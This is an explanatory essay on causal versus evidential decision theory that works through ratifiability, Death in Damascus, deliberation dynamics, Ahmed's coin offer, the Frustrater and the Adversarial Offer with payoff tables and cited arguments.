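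An action is ratifiable if it still has the highest causal expected utility once the agent is sure of taking it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea to help evidential decision theory reach the same verdicts as causal decision theory, and Paul Weirich and William Harper then gave it a causal form. If the man is sure he will go to Aleppo, and Death is right with probability r, then Aleppo is worth 100(1 − r) and Damascus 100r, so Aleppo is not ratifiable whenever r is above one half. Damascus is not ratifiable either, for the same reason. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is ratifiable, because an agent sure that it will two-box expects $1 from both boxes and nothing from the big box alone.

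If rational agents may choose only ratifiable actions, the man has no rational choice. *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (Joyce, 2012) attributes that requirement to Harper, Weirich and Sobel, but rejects it.

EDT gives both cities the same value, so it doesn't recommend one over the other. If the camel to Aleppo costs 1, V(Aleppo) is −1 and V(Damascus) is still 0, so EDT recommends staying in Damascus. CDT remains unstable, and the cities' expected utilities are now equal at p = 0.495 instead of 0.5.

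A free coin toss would also help, if Death can't predict how the coin will land. Once the man is sure that he will toss it, he expects 50 from the toss and 50 from going straight to either city, so tossing is ratifiable. Armendt notes that Weirich ruled this out by supposing that Death would know if the man randomised, and would then find him wherever he was.

### Deliberating until the cities are level

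Several defenders of CDT think the instability comes from acting before deliberation is finished. Joyce compares the man to a blackjack player who has not yet looked at one of her own cards. She can calculate whether to ask for another card without looking, but it would be foolish to act on that calculation when she could easily look first. Similarly, by noticing that Aleppo currently seems better, the man gets evidence, without any effort, about where he will go and so about what the book says. Under Joyce's principle of Full Information, he should act on his expected utilities only when they reflect all such evidence.

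Brian Skyrms had already built a model of this process, in which the agent repeats two steps. It calculates C(a) for each action, then raises its credence that it will take the actions that do better than its current average forecast and lowers its credence in those that do worse. One rule that Joyce gives for the second step, with utilities measured from the worst outcome, is

new P(a) = old P(a) × C(a) / Σ_b P(b) × C(b)

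Suppose Death is right 80% of the time and the man starts out 90% sure he will go to Aleppo. Aleppo has a causal expected utility of 26 and Damascus 74, for a weighted average of 30.8. His credence in Aleppo falls to 0.9 × 26 / 30.8, or about 76%. The next two steps lower it to 62% and then 55%, and it eventually settles at 50%. With a perfect Death, the same rule reaches 50% in one step, unless he starts out certain of one city. At 50%, both cities have a causal expected utility of 50, so he has no reason to favor either one.

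Philosophers who accept this picture disagree about what follows from it. Frank Arntzenius holds that an ideally rational person is always at the balance point, and that acting from there amounts to performing a mixture of the two actions. Joyce holds that the man has to deliberate until he reaches that point, and may then choose either city or a mixture. Armendt thinks CDT gives correct advice at every moment during deliberation. If the man must act while he is only 40% inclined to go to Aleppo, then Aleppo is worth 60 to him and he should go. Armendt also points out that deliberating takes time, and suggests that the man could just pick a city, a shortcut all three can accept.

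Plommer (2015) argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that Arntzenius's proposal relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities, and tentatively prefers Joyce's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both proposals because they think deliberation should settle on an option.

Joyce was answering Andy Egan, who in 2007 published several proposed counterexamples to CDT. In Joyce's version of one of them, an agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing −30, and not shooting 0. One person in five has a brain lesion. 80% of people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss. Only 10% of people without it shoot, and they always hit. Before deliberating, the agent is 20% confident that it has the lesion, so C(shoot) is 2 and CDT seems to recommend shooting. But two-thirds of those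 who shoot have the lesion, so V(shoot) is about −16.7.

Egan took this as evidence that CDT recommends an irrational act. Joyce replies that an agent drawn towards shooting should become more confident that it has the lesion. Its credence in the lesion settles at 25%, where shooting is worth 0, and CDT then permits the agent to shoot or refrain. This answers the charge that CDT requires shooting. However, Joyce also assumes that shooting is still evidence of the lesion at that credence, so the agents who shoot will still average less than 0.

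### The gap at the balance point

Deliberation doesn't remove the gap in Death in Damascus either. The average gap, 200p(1 − p), is largest when p is one half, which is where deliberation leads. Both men die, but the average forecast is 1.98 for a man who is 99% sure he will go to Aleppo and 50 for one who has finished deliberating.

The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a milder case in which the agent may take one of three boxes. The transparent box holds £100. A demon filled the red and green boxes after predicting the agent's choice.

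| Predicted choice | Red pays | Green pays | Transparent pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | £120 | £130 | £100 |
| Green | £90 | £70 | £100 |
| Transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If the agent starts with equal credence in the three predictions, CDT favours red, but an agent sure of taking red would prefer green. With a perfect demon, Joyce's rule leads the agent to a probability of two-thirds for red and one-third for green. CDT then gives red and green an expected value of £110 each, so the agent does not take the transparent box. But red pays £120 and green pays £70, so the agent gets about £103 on average, less than the £110 it expected. An agent that follows EDT takes red and always gets £120.

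Whether there is still a gap at the balance point depends on how much Death can predict. If Death can foresee that the man will end up evenly split, but not which city the man will then pick, Death has to guess. The man survives half the time, V is 50 for each city, and there is no gap. This is like the reflective oracle, which could reveal a randomising agent's probabilities but not the result of its next draw. If Death can also foresee how the man will break the tie, Death knows more about the man's action than the man does, V stays at 0, and the gap remains.

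Learning which way he is about to go doesn't solve the man's problem. If he notices that he is walking to the stable, he becomes confident that the book lists Aleppo, and under CDT he should turn round. He can remain at the balance point only while he doesn't know what he will do.

Because Death predicts perfectly, the man is certain that he will die, even though he values each city at 50. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stresses this in an exchange the institute published. He says followers of CDT know they can't escape Death, but the theory makes them imagine they can. Joyce can accept this description, because he allows that an agent may rationally choose an action it knows it will regret. Arntzenius, by contrast, counts foreseeable regret against a choice.

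Schwarz raises a different problem for the idea that deliberation always settles what to do. Suppose Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but Death's sister will kill the man at once if he ends up undecided. He then dies if he reaches the balance point, but has a 40% chance of living if he settles on either city. Schwarz suggests that he should just pick a city, although neither choice is ratifiable.

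### A coin for sale

In *Dicing with Death* (2014), Ahmed gives the man a third option. A merchant offers to toss a fair coin that will send the man to Aleppo on heads and leave him in Damascus on tails. Death can predict whether the man will accept, but not how the coin will land. Suppose the merchant charges 1.

Let q be the man's credence that the book says Aleppo. Then

C(Aleppo) = 100(1 − q)

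C(Damascus) = 100q

C(coin) = 50 − 1 = 49

The first two figures always add up to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or more. CDT therefore never recommends the coin, whatever the man believes about the book. If he is evenly split, CDT values the cities at 50 each and the coin at 49.

The conditional expected utilities are close to 0 for each city and 49 for the coin. CDT's expected utility for the coin matches the conditional one, because how the coin lands is independent of what Death wrote. CDT is therefore comparing an accurate figure for the coin with figures for the two cities that are far too high. People who refuse the coin almost always die, while those who buy it survive half the time. EDT would pay almost 50 for the toss, and CDT would pay nothing.

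Buying the coin isn't ratifiable either, so none of the three options is. If the man is sure he will buy it, he should think the book equally likely to name either city, so he could save the fee by going straight to one of them. But if he goes straight to Aleppo for this reason, Death will probably have predicted it.

In *On Dicing with Death*, a defence of CDT, Lu (2018) breaks Ahmed's argument into three premises: CDT doesn't recommend buying the coin, buying it is the only rational choice, and a theory that fails to recommend the only rational choice can't be correct. Lu accepts the first and disputes the other two.

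### Who can predict how the tie breaks

Lu's first reply is that the man doesn't need the merchant. Harper suggested that someone at the balance point has, by deliberating, become a chance device. If so, the man can already choose at random for free, or he could toss a coin of his own, so CDT is right that he shouldn't pay for one.

This works only if Death can't predict the free device. Schwarz goes through the possibilities in *Dicing with death*, a blog post with the same title as Ahmed's paper. With the payoffs used here, he scores the two theories as follows, assuming at first that CDT recommends staying undecided until something breaks the tie.

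| What Death can predict | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 50 | 49 |
| Only the coin | 50 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 49 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in two of the four cases and EDT in one. But EDT scores lower in the first two rows only because staying undecided isn't one of its options. If it were, staying undecided would have a V of 50 and EDT would choose it too. In the third row, which is the case Ahmed has in mind, staying undecided would have a V of 0, so EDT would still buy the coin even if the option were added.

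Schwarz then argues that CDT doesn't recommend indecision in the third case after all. Someone undecided in that case can be certain that Death will find him, so indecision is worth 0, less than either city or the coin. Skyrms's model normally values indecision at the weighted average of the C figures, but Schwarz thinks that value is wrong when being undecided is fatal. He concludes that no decision or state of indecision is stable, and suggests that CDT may give no recommendation.

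To show that this isn't absurd, Schwarz supposes instead that the man must give up his arms to get the coin. If the man is confident that he will do so, he should think that Death may be in either city, so going straight to Aleppo offers the same chance of survival and lets him keep his arms. Schwarz suspects that people favour the coin because they can see that going to either city is a mistake and assume that some option must be rational.

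But the man has to do something, and Schwarz allows that CDT could add a rule for ranking the unstable states. If the rule ranks each state by what the man should expect while he is in it, being resolved to toss the coin comes out best, and CDT would recommend buying the coin. However, the values used in that ranking are 0 for indecision, about 0 for resolving on either city and 49 for resolving on the coin, which are the same as the evidential figures. The rule therefore gets the answer Ahmed wants by using V when C gives no stable answer.

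### Whether such a Death is possible

Lu's second reply is that anyone who could predict the man's choice could also predict the coin. He considers two ways Death might predict the choice. Death might fit a statistical model to the man's past behaviour, but the man has never been in this situation, so his past is a poor guide. Or Death might simulate the man's reasoning, but the simulation would stop at the balance point, because from there even the man can't tell what he will do.

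Neither argument rules out the case. A tie-break that looks random to the man may follow a pattern that someone else can see. For example, he might always settle on the first option he thought of without realizing it. A simulation detailed enough to include that habit would predict his choice, even though it could not predict a truly undetermined coin toss.

Death also needs much less skill than Lu assumes. If he is right with probability r whichever city the man picks, going to a city yields 100(1 − r) on average, which is less than the coin's 49 once r exceeds 51%. A predictor who does slightly better than chance is easy to imagine, and CDT refuses the coin against that predictor too.

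In the MIRI exchange, an anonymous critic makes the related complaint that the problem can't arise for a rational agent. If Death is certain to find an agent that follows CDT, the agent either has false beliefs about what it will do or fails to choose the best response to its beliefs. Soares answers that this conflict depends on CDT's own account of the best response. An agent that stays in Damascus to avoid the cost of the journey can have accurate beliefs, provided it doesn't judge its options by CDT. He adds that a machine built to follow the plain CDT formula would crash or loop forever, and that Joyce's and Arntzenius's versions avoid this but still give unsatisfactory results. Soares and Levinstein (2017) use such cases to argue for a rival theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

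### Two penalty kicks

Even if such a Death is possible, Lu thinks buying the coin is a mistake. He compares two penalty kicks to explain why buying it seems attractive. In the first, a goalkeeper who has saved 99% of penalties watches the kicker's face and muscles to see which way the ball will go. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction at the last moment and leaves a small scar. Everyone, including followers of CDT, agrees that the kicker should use it, because it deprives the goalkeeper of information he has yet to use.

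In the second case, the goalkeeper makes his prediction when the kicker steps onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. His success rate is still 99%. Lu says that the gadget doesn't help the kicker and leaves him with a scar, since the goalkeeper has already settled which way to dive. Lu thinks people want to buy the merchant's coin because they confuse Death with the first goalkeeper, when Death is like the second.

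The comparison does bring out the fact CDT relies on, which is that the gadget can't change which way the goalkeeper dives. But if his record with his eyes closed really is 99%, kickers who choose for themselves score 1% of the time and kickers who use the gadget score 50%. The intuition that the gadget is useless may come from doubting that anyone could save 99% of penalties with his eyes closed. Lu anticipates this and says he has the same doubt about Death. But then the example supports his earlier claim that the case is impossible. If the case is possible, the example gives us little reason to refuse the coin.

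### The same options for everyone

Lu concedes that followers of CDT "will fare badly" if the case is genuine and they can't randomise for free. He blames the situation, as two-boxers do in Newcomb's problem. He says that rationality only requires us to do the best we can with the options we have, and that meeting Death leaves us with bad ones.

This defence is weaker here than in Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers can say they never had a chance at the larger prize, because the big box was empty when they chose. Here, everyone who meets Death can choose between a city worth 100, a city worth 0 and a coin that pays 99 or −1. The man who dies in Aleppo could have lived by staying in Damascus. He and the man who buys the coin had equally good options and differ only in how they chose. Wells relied on the same kind of equality when he argued that EDT loses money in his case with the light.

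The man had no way of knowing which city was safe, so a defender of CDT can still call him unlucky. But he could foresee that he would almost certainly be unlucky if he chose for himself, and he could have cut that risk to about one half for a fee of 1. According to CDT, he should not pay, because his choice has no effect on where Death goes. The disagreement over whether this is a good reason is the same as in Newcomb's problem, except that there one side starts with better boxes.

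Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, warns against concluding much from average returns. He says that for almost any two theories, each does better on average in some cases, and he describes a case in which EDT does predictably worse. This is a good objection to ranking theories by their winnings, but it doesn't fully answer Ahmed, whose argument needs only one case in which CDT gives the wrong advice.

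Some philosophers would rather amend CDT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gallow and David Barnett measure how far each option falls short of being ratifiable. With two options, A and B, A's score is the value of A minus the value of B, both calculated assuming the agent takes A. The agent should choose the option with the higher score.

Suppose the man could only go to Aleppo or buy the coin. Aleppo scores 0 − 49 = −49, because someone sure of going there would expect to gain 49 by buying the coin instead. The coin scores 49 − 50 = −1, because someone sure of buying it would expect to gain only the fee by going to Aleppo. The amended theory therefore recommends the coin, using only causal expected utilities. When the choice is between the two cities and the camel costs 1, Aleppo scores −101 and Damascus −99, so the man should stay in Damascus.

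Spencer objects that the amendment sometimes forbids an option that the agent will in fact take and that has better prospects than any other. Gallow himself argues that any theory that removes instability must also give up the sure-thing principle, a relative of the dominance reasoning that leads causal decision theorists to take both boxes. In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon calls it an open problem how causal decision theorists should respond to pure instability.

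## Choosing an option known not to be the best (the Frustrater)

Lu's replies to the merchant's offer depend on whether Death could foresee the man's choice without foreseeing the coin. Spencer and Wells describe a similar case without a coin. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope. The envelope holds $40, and the two closed boxes hold $100 between them. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater has already divided the $100 to thwart the agent.

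| Prediction | Box A | Box B | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes box A | $0 | $100 | $40 |
| The agent takes box B | $100 | $0 | $40 |
| The agent takes the envelope | $50 | $50 | $40 |

The agent knows all this. Let a, b and e be its credences that it will take box A, box B and the envelope, and suppose for simplicity that the Frustrater is never wrong. Then

C(A) = 100b + 50e

C(B) = 100a + 50e

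C(envelope) = 40

The figures for the two boxes add up to 100(a + b + e), which is $100, so at least one of them is $50 or more. CDT therefore always rates at least one box above the envelope. This holds even if the Frustrater makes mistakes, because the boxes together hold $100 whatever she predicted.

The conditional expected utilities are $0 for each box and $40 for the envelope, so EDT recommends the envelope. The envelope's expected utility equals what taking it yields, since it pays $40 in every state. An agent who thinks she is equally likely to take either box expects $50 from each but gets nothing from the one she takes. Similarly, the man in Damascus valued going to each city at 50 but died.

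The Frustrater doesn't have to be very good at predicting. Suppose she is right with probability r whatever the agent does, and when she is wrong, she is equally likely to have predicted either of the other two options. A box then yields 75(1 − r) dollars on average, which is less than $40 once r exceeds about 47%. Random guessing would make her right about 33% of the time.

Spencer and Wells also give an everyday version. A commuter can drive home on either of two highways or take a ferry. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but the faster highway changes from day to day. She believes commuters think alike, so if she picks a highway, she should expect the other one to be faster. Taking the ferry is sensible even though it is never the fastest route. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer instead charge for the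 boxes, so a buyer can lose money.

### Knowing that another option is better

The agent knows before it chooses that if it takes the envelope, a query will always show that a box would have paid more, because at least one box holds $50 or more.

That alone doesn't make the choice irrational, as another example from Spencer and Wells shows. The middle of three boxes holds $9. One of the outer boxes holds $10 and the other is empty, and the agent has no idea which is which. The agent should take the $9, despite being certain that one of the outer boxes holds more. This is also the rational choice under CDT, because each outer box has a causal expected utility of $5.

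In that example, the agent can't say which box is better. By contrast, an agent in the Frustrater that is sure it will take the envelope knows that both boxes hold $50, so it knows that taking box A would pay $10 more. But agents that do take box A find it empty. Box A holds $50 in the runs where the agent takes the envelope, so the agent can collect that money only by doing something the Frustrater failed to predict.

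An agent that takes the envelope finds afterwards that it could have had $10 more, and one that takes a box finds that it could have had $100 more. If it were never rational to choose an option that you expect a query to show is second best, no choice here would be rational. Gallow and Barnett's amendment to CDT, described in the previous section, compares options by how far they fall short of being ratifiable. The envelope falls short by $10 and each box by $100, so the amended theory favours the envelope.

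Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, objects that theories of this kind conflict with the platitude that an agent may always choose an option it knows to be its best. Suppose red pays $10 and blue pays $9 if the predictor expected red, while red pays nothing and blue pays $10 if he expected blue. Red scores 1 and blue scores 10. The amended theory therefore requires the agent to take blue, even if the agent knows that it is about to take red and that red pays more. Gallow, in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, accepts that his theory conflicts with the platitude, but replies that standard CDT and Spencer's own theory do too.

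### What followers of CDT can say

Solomon argues that the Frustrater poses no problem for CDT beyond those familiar from cases like Death in Damascus. This is true of the boxes, which have the same structure as the two cities. But the envelope rules out some earlier replies, such as those that depend on whether a predictor could foresee a coin toss, because it pays $40 without any toss.

A follower of CDT might still prefer to choose a box at random. Spencer and Wells rule this out by assuming that the agent can't randomise, or that the Frustrater detects and severely punishes randomising. Deliberation doesn't lead to the envelope either. If the agent leans equally towards the two boxes, it values each at $50, however likely it is to take the envelope. Under Joyce's rule, the agent's credence that it will take the envelope falls at every step of deliberation, even from 99%.

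Spencer and Wells concede in a note that CDT recommends the envelope if the agent first decides whether to give it up and only then picks a box. The agent can foresee that it would probably pick the empty box, so it keeps the envelope. This concession seems too generous. An agent that is nearly sure it will keep the envelope should think that each box holds $50, so giving up the envelope looks worth about $50, which is more than the $40 in the envelope. If the predictor is perfect and e is the agent's credence that it will keep the envelope, giving up the envelope has a causal expected utility of 50e, so CDT recommends keeping it only while e is below 0.8.

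Two-boxers say they end up poor because they face an empty box. Followers of CDT can't say this here, because everyone chooses among options that contain $140 in total. Agents who take a box could have had $100, while those who take the envelope could have had at most $50, yet the box-takers leave with nothing. A defender of CDT can still insist that an agent should act on its credences about what is already in the boxes, but can't explain the box-takers' result by saying they had less money available to them.

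### Expected utility as an estimate of actual value

The Frustrater raises the question of why objective counterfactuals should have any authority over a choice. One answer is that expected utility is supposed to be an estimate of them. Bacon makes this a condition: an action's expected utility has to be the expectation of its actual value. In symbols, with av(a) for the actual value of a and v for its possible amounts,

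expected utility of a = Σ_v P(av(a) = v) × v

Bacon finds that Stalnaker's form of CDT meets this condition and that Jeffrey's theory, the standard form of EDT, fails it.

In the Frustrater, the actual values of the two boxes add up to $100 in every state, so their expected values must also add up to $100, whatever probabilities the agent assigns to the states. But EDT's values for the boxes, V(A) and V(B), add up to $0, so no single set of beliefs about the boxes can produce both. EDT uses one set of beliefs to evaluate box A and another to evaluate box B.

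If we accept Bacon's condition, only C is really expected utility. Defenders of EDT can answer that V is also an expectation of actual value, calculated on the assumption that the agent takes the action. Bacon's condition therefore doesn't explain why C, the unconditional expectation, should guide choice, and an agent who follows C in the Frustrater gets nothing.

### When EDT forbids the best option

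Ahmed and Spencer's *Objective Value is Always Newcombizable* starts from the principle that, if options have objective values, an agent that is certain which option has the highest value should always be permitted to choose it. They argue that EDT sometimes forbids choosing that option.

Ahmed and Spencer think the argument from Newcomb's problem fails, although the problem seems to be an obvious example. If an option's objective value is the sum a query would return, the agent is certain that two-boxing has the higher objective value, and EDT forbids two-boxing. Ahmed and Spencer also reject an argument from "Expectationism", apparently a requirement like Bacon's.

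An evidential decision theorist can define objective value as something other than what a query returns. Spencer and Wells report a suggestion like this from Ahmed, a one-boxer. An option's actual value is what the agent would expect from it after learning every fact that the agent's choice doesn't influence. Ahmed's "e-actual value" is what the agent would expect after learning every fact that the choice is no evidence about. With a perfect predictor, the choice is evidence about what the big box contains, so in Demski's version one-boxing has an e-actual value of $10 and two-boxing $1, which makes one-boxing objectively best on this measure.

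EDT can never forbid an option that the agent knows to have the highest e-actual value. V(a) is an average of the possible e-actual values of a, and the weights are the same for every action because the choice gives no evidence about them. An option that has the highest e-actual value in every possible case must therefore have the highest V.

But e-actual value ranks options strangely in other cases. Suppose the Frustrater has left $100 in box A and nothing in box B. Spencer and Wells think it clear that the agent objectively ought to take box A, and a friend who had looked inside would surely say so. But the envelope has the highest e-actual value, because the agent's choice is evidence about what is in the boxes. In the example with $9 in the middle, suppose the agent thinks it has a very slight knack for picking the $10 box. Then its choice is evidence about the outer boxes too, and the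 middle box has the highest e-actual value wherever the $10 is. E-actual value therefore depends on how good the agent thinks its intuition is, which doesn't seem very objective.

Ahmed and Spencer's third argument, which they think succeeds, is that objective value is always "Newcombizable". Suppose a predictor sets the objective values of two options before the agent chooses. He sets them at 1 and 0 if he expects the first option, and at 11 and 10 if he expects the second. The agent is certain that the first option is better by 1, but V is 1 for the first option and 10 for the second, so EDT forbids the first. This construction works for any kind of value that someone could settle in advance and that doesn't depend on the agent's credences about its own choice. It doesn't work for E-actual value, which does depend on those credences.

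One of the two ways to resolve the conflict is to reject EDT, and Schwarz gives a reason to do so. Suppose an agent morally ought to do whatever would have the best consequences, and she knows which act that is. In a moral version of Newcomb's problem, EDT implies that a morally perfect agent is irrational to choose the act she knows she ought to choose. Schwarz thinks we should prefer a decision theory that avoids this. He adds that the argument counts against every theory that recommends one-boxing, and that it works under almost every sensible moral theory.

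The other response is to give up objective values. A one-boxer who does this can still agree that the small box holds a dollar and that a query would return $11 for two-boxing, but it must deny that these sums make two-boxing the better option. It must then explain why a friend who looks into the boxes and says "take both" seems to be giving good advice, when on this view she is only describing the boxes.

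Muñoz and Spencer (2020), in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, argue more generally that known facts about what one objectively ought to do have no special authority as a guide. They use a monotonicity principle, which says roughly that if I ought to do something, I ought to do whatever that involves. In the example with $9 in the middle, the agent objectively ought to take the box with $10, which involves taking an outer box. The agent therefore knows that it objectively ought to take an outer box, yet it would be foolish to take one. This doesn't show that an agent could rationally ignore the objective "ought" if it knew which box was best.

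### Rejecting CDT and taking both boxes

Spencer and Wells conclude that CDT is wrong about the Frustrater but right about Newcomb's problem. They also reject the dominance principle behind the usual argument for two-boxing. Their example has a white button and a black button, each connected to a box. One box holds $100 and the other is empty. The agent gets the contents of the box connected to the button it presses, plus $5 if it presses with its right hand.

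Another predictor has put the $100 in the box for the button she didn't expect the agent to press. Her predictions are right 90% of the time for right-handed presses but only 50% of the time for left-handed ones. Whatever is in the boxes, pressing either button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with the left, so CDT rules out using the left hand. But right-handed presses pay $15 on average, while left-handed ones pay $50. Spencer and Wells say the agent should use its left hand.

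One-boxers also choose a dominated option because people who choose it do better, but Spencer and Wells reject one-boxing because they see two differences between the cases. One-boxers find more money waiting for them than two-boxers do, whereas the people pressing buttons all have $105 in the room with them. More importantly, the cases differ in what the agent can know while it acts.

They say that an agent has stable access to a quantity if it can know that some option has the most of it, and could still know this after learning that it takes that option. In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows that two-boxing has the highest actual value, and still knows this when it learns that it is taking both boxes. In the Frustrater, an agent sure that it will take the envelope knows that box A holds more, but it loses this knowledge as soon as it learns that it is taking box A.

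Spencer and Wells propose that an agent should choose by actual value whenever they have stable access to it. This gives them a new argument for two-boxing that doesn't use the dominance principle. They apply the same condition to causal expected utility, so the agent should maximise it in Newcomb's problem but needn't do so in the Frustrater. One-boxers can resist this argument by denying that actual value is the objective value, so Ahmed's alternative is important here.

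Stable access resembles ratifiability, but it does a different job. Skyrms's example of three shells brings out the difference.

| Predicted choice | Shell J | Shell K | Shell L |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| K | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| L | $0 | $10 | $9 |

Only shell J is ratifiable, so under a theory on which agents should always prefer ratifiable options, the agent should take J even if it is almost sure that J is empty. Spencer and Wells think this is clearly wrong, because being ratifiable doesn't make an option more valuable. On their view, causal expected utility doesn't determine what an agent should do unless the agent is already confident of taking J, because otherwise the agent lacks stable access to it. They accept, however, that an agent already confident of taking J must take it. With a reliable predictor, that agent gets about $1, while agents who take K or L get about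 $9.

Their rule also gives the agent no reason to take the envelope, since it only removes CDT's objection to doing so. In a note, they suggest that the agent should fall back on the most causally fine-grained expected value to which it has stable access. Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, defends the broader idea that no single quantity determines rational choice in every problem.

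Such a theory needs a rule for when to use one quantity rather than another. Borchert and Spencer, in *Newcomb, Frustrated*, combine the Frustrater with Newcomb's problem to show how hard it is to justify both two-boxing and taking the envelope. Many people accept both verdicts, but neither C nor V supports both.

### Payoffs that no query could reveal

The argument so far has relied on boxes that somebody can open. Bacon points out that actual values may be indeterminate or unknowable. For example, if nobody flips a coin because the agent declined the bet, no experiment will reveal how it would have landed, even if there is a fact about that.

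Indeterminate values are harder to fit into an expected utility calculation than unknowable ones. Even if nobody could ever check whether an agent would win, it can be 50% confident that it would win and 50% confident that it would lose, and calculate an expectation from that. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, imagines paying $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. The buyer will lose either $99 or $100. If it is indeterminate which, we might count both "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" as false. Stalnaker's formula then gives each a probability of zero and values the bet at $0, so it permits a purchase that is certain to lose at least $99.

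Lewis avoided this result by asking only what the chances would be. With a fair coin, the bet has a half chance of losing $99 and a half chance of losing $100, so it is worth −$99.50. Joyce doubts that even the chances are always determinate. For example, he thinks there is no fact about what the chance of becoming a dentist would be for a child you never have.

Actual value is therefore a broader notion than an objective counterfactual, which must be fixed by the environment and possible to check. Someone who thinks actual values are often indeterminate has a reason to doubt Bacon's condition as a general rule. But that doubt doesn't defend CDT or EDT in the Frustrater case, because the amounts in the boxes are already fixed.

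### Counterfactual or causal

CDT's formulas refer to what would happen if the agent took an action, and most of them don't refer to causes. Gallow reports that Brian Hedden argued in 2023 for a "counterfactual decision theory", which Hedden considers different from CDT and better. Gallow replies that this theory is the most popular version of CDT. It is the theory that Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper proposed.

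In one of Hedden's examples, I want a window broken and a rock is already flying towards it. If I throw my own rock, it will knock the first one aside and break the window. My throw would cause the breakage, but the window will break whether I throw or not, so throwing only wastes energy. Hedden grants that existing versions of CDT say not to throw, but thinks this departs from their guiding idea that an act is good if it is likely to cause good results. Gallow distinguishes causing an event from influencing whether it happens. My throw wouldn't influence whether the window breaks, and he argues that CDT's founders usually had influence in mind.

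Hedden also claims that CDT ignores the value of the act itself. Suppose I like walking and cake, and dinner is already prepared. Going for a walk doesn't cause me to go for a walk, so a theory that counted only effects would leave out my enjoyment of it. In Gallow's reply, a walk followed by cake is worth 4, a walk without cake or cake without a walk is worth 2, and having neither is worth 0. If cake is 50% likely, walking has a causal expected utility of 3 and staying at home has 1. Lewis's formula includes the value of the walk because it evaluates the act together with each state.

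Hedden's third example is a pair of bets on Q, the claim that the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature together entail that the agent takes bet A.

| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | +$1 | −$10 |
| Bet B | +$10 | −$1 |

Because the agent is almost certain that the laws are deterministic, it expects to win $1 if it takes bet A and lose $1 if it takes bet B. Hedden argues that CDT nevertheless recommends B, because the past and the laws are outside the agent's control and B pays $9 more whether Q is true or false. Gallow objects that nobody can take bet B while Q is true, so the $10 that B would pay if Q were true is not a possible payoff. Q can't be one of Lewis's states, which must be compatible with every action.

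What bet A would have paid an agent that took B depends on how we imagine the agent choosing differently. If we imagine that the distant past was very slightly different, Q would have been true and bet A would have paid $1. On that reading, every version of CDT recommends A. If we hold the past fixed and imagine a small violation of the laws, Gallow argues that bet A would have lost $10. With p as the agent's credence that it will take A,

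C(A) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10) = 11p − 10

C(B) = −1

CDT then recommends A if p is above 9/11 and B if p is below it. V(A) is $1, so causal expected utility undervalues bet A by $11(1 − p), even though there is no predictor. Hedden's theory gives the same figures on the same reading of the counterfactuals. Gallow seems right that the two sides disagree mainly about a name, except over what to do when counterfactuals are indeterminate.

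There is less to dispute in environments where queries make sense, because the program W_A in *Reflective Oracles* specifies what stays the same when the agent's output changes. The contents of the Frustrater's boxes stay the same whichever box the agent chooses. Counterfactual decision theory therefore assigns the two boxes values that add up to $100, as CDT does, and also turns down the envelope.

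## Buying a box that is probably empty (the Adversarial Offer)

An agent that takes one of the Frustrater's boxes usually gets nothing, but it also pays nothing. In the Adversarial Offer, a case from *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer remove the envelope and charge for the boxes, so an agent that follows CDT loses money it already had.

A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may purchase at most one. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not purchase. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer cares only about the average amount of money it makes, and it can't randomise in a way the seller can't foresee.

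| Prediction | Buying box 1 | Buying box 2 | Buying neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | −$1 | +$2 | $0 |
| Box 2 | +$2 | −$1 | $0 |
| Neither | +$2 | +$2 | $0 |

The box that the buyer purchases is empty whenever the seller predicted correctly, so it holds $3 only 25% of the time:

V(box 1) = V(box 2) = 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −$0.25

Buying neither box has a V of $0, so EDT recommends keeping the dollar. If the buyer purchases a box, the seller makes 25 cents on average.

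Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a case in which the agent loses money voluntarily. They grant that no theory can earn the most in every problem, but this buyer could have declined the offer and kept its money. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a follower of CDT expects the big box to be empty and won't pay more for a chance to play than the small box is worth. A causal decision theorist might also not worry about Newcomb's problem because nobody is likely to run it, but a seller who can predict such buyers has a financial motive to find them and make the Adversarial Offer.

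### Why CDT has to buy

Let p1, p2 and p0 be the buyer's credences that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 and no purchase. Box 1 holds money if she predicted anything other than box 1, and likewise for box 2, so

P(money in box 1) = p0 + p2

P(money in box 2) = p0 + p1

The two probabilities add up to 2p0 + p1 + p2. Since the three credences add up to one, this sum is 1 + p0, which is at least 1. At least one box therefore holds money with probability 1/2 or more, and for that box

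C ≥ 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50

Declining has a C of $0, so CDT recommends buying a box whatever the buyer believes about the prediction.

In an online discussion with Oesterheld, one reader objected that a causal decision theorist would surely see that a box is worth only 75 cents if its seller is right 75% of the time. Oesterheld answered that this figure is conditional on buying the box, so it is a value of V, not of C.

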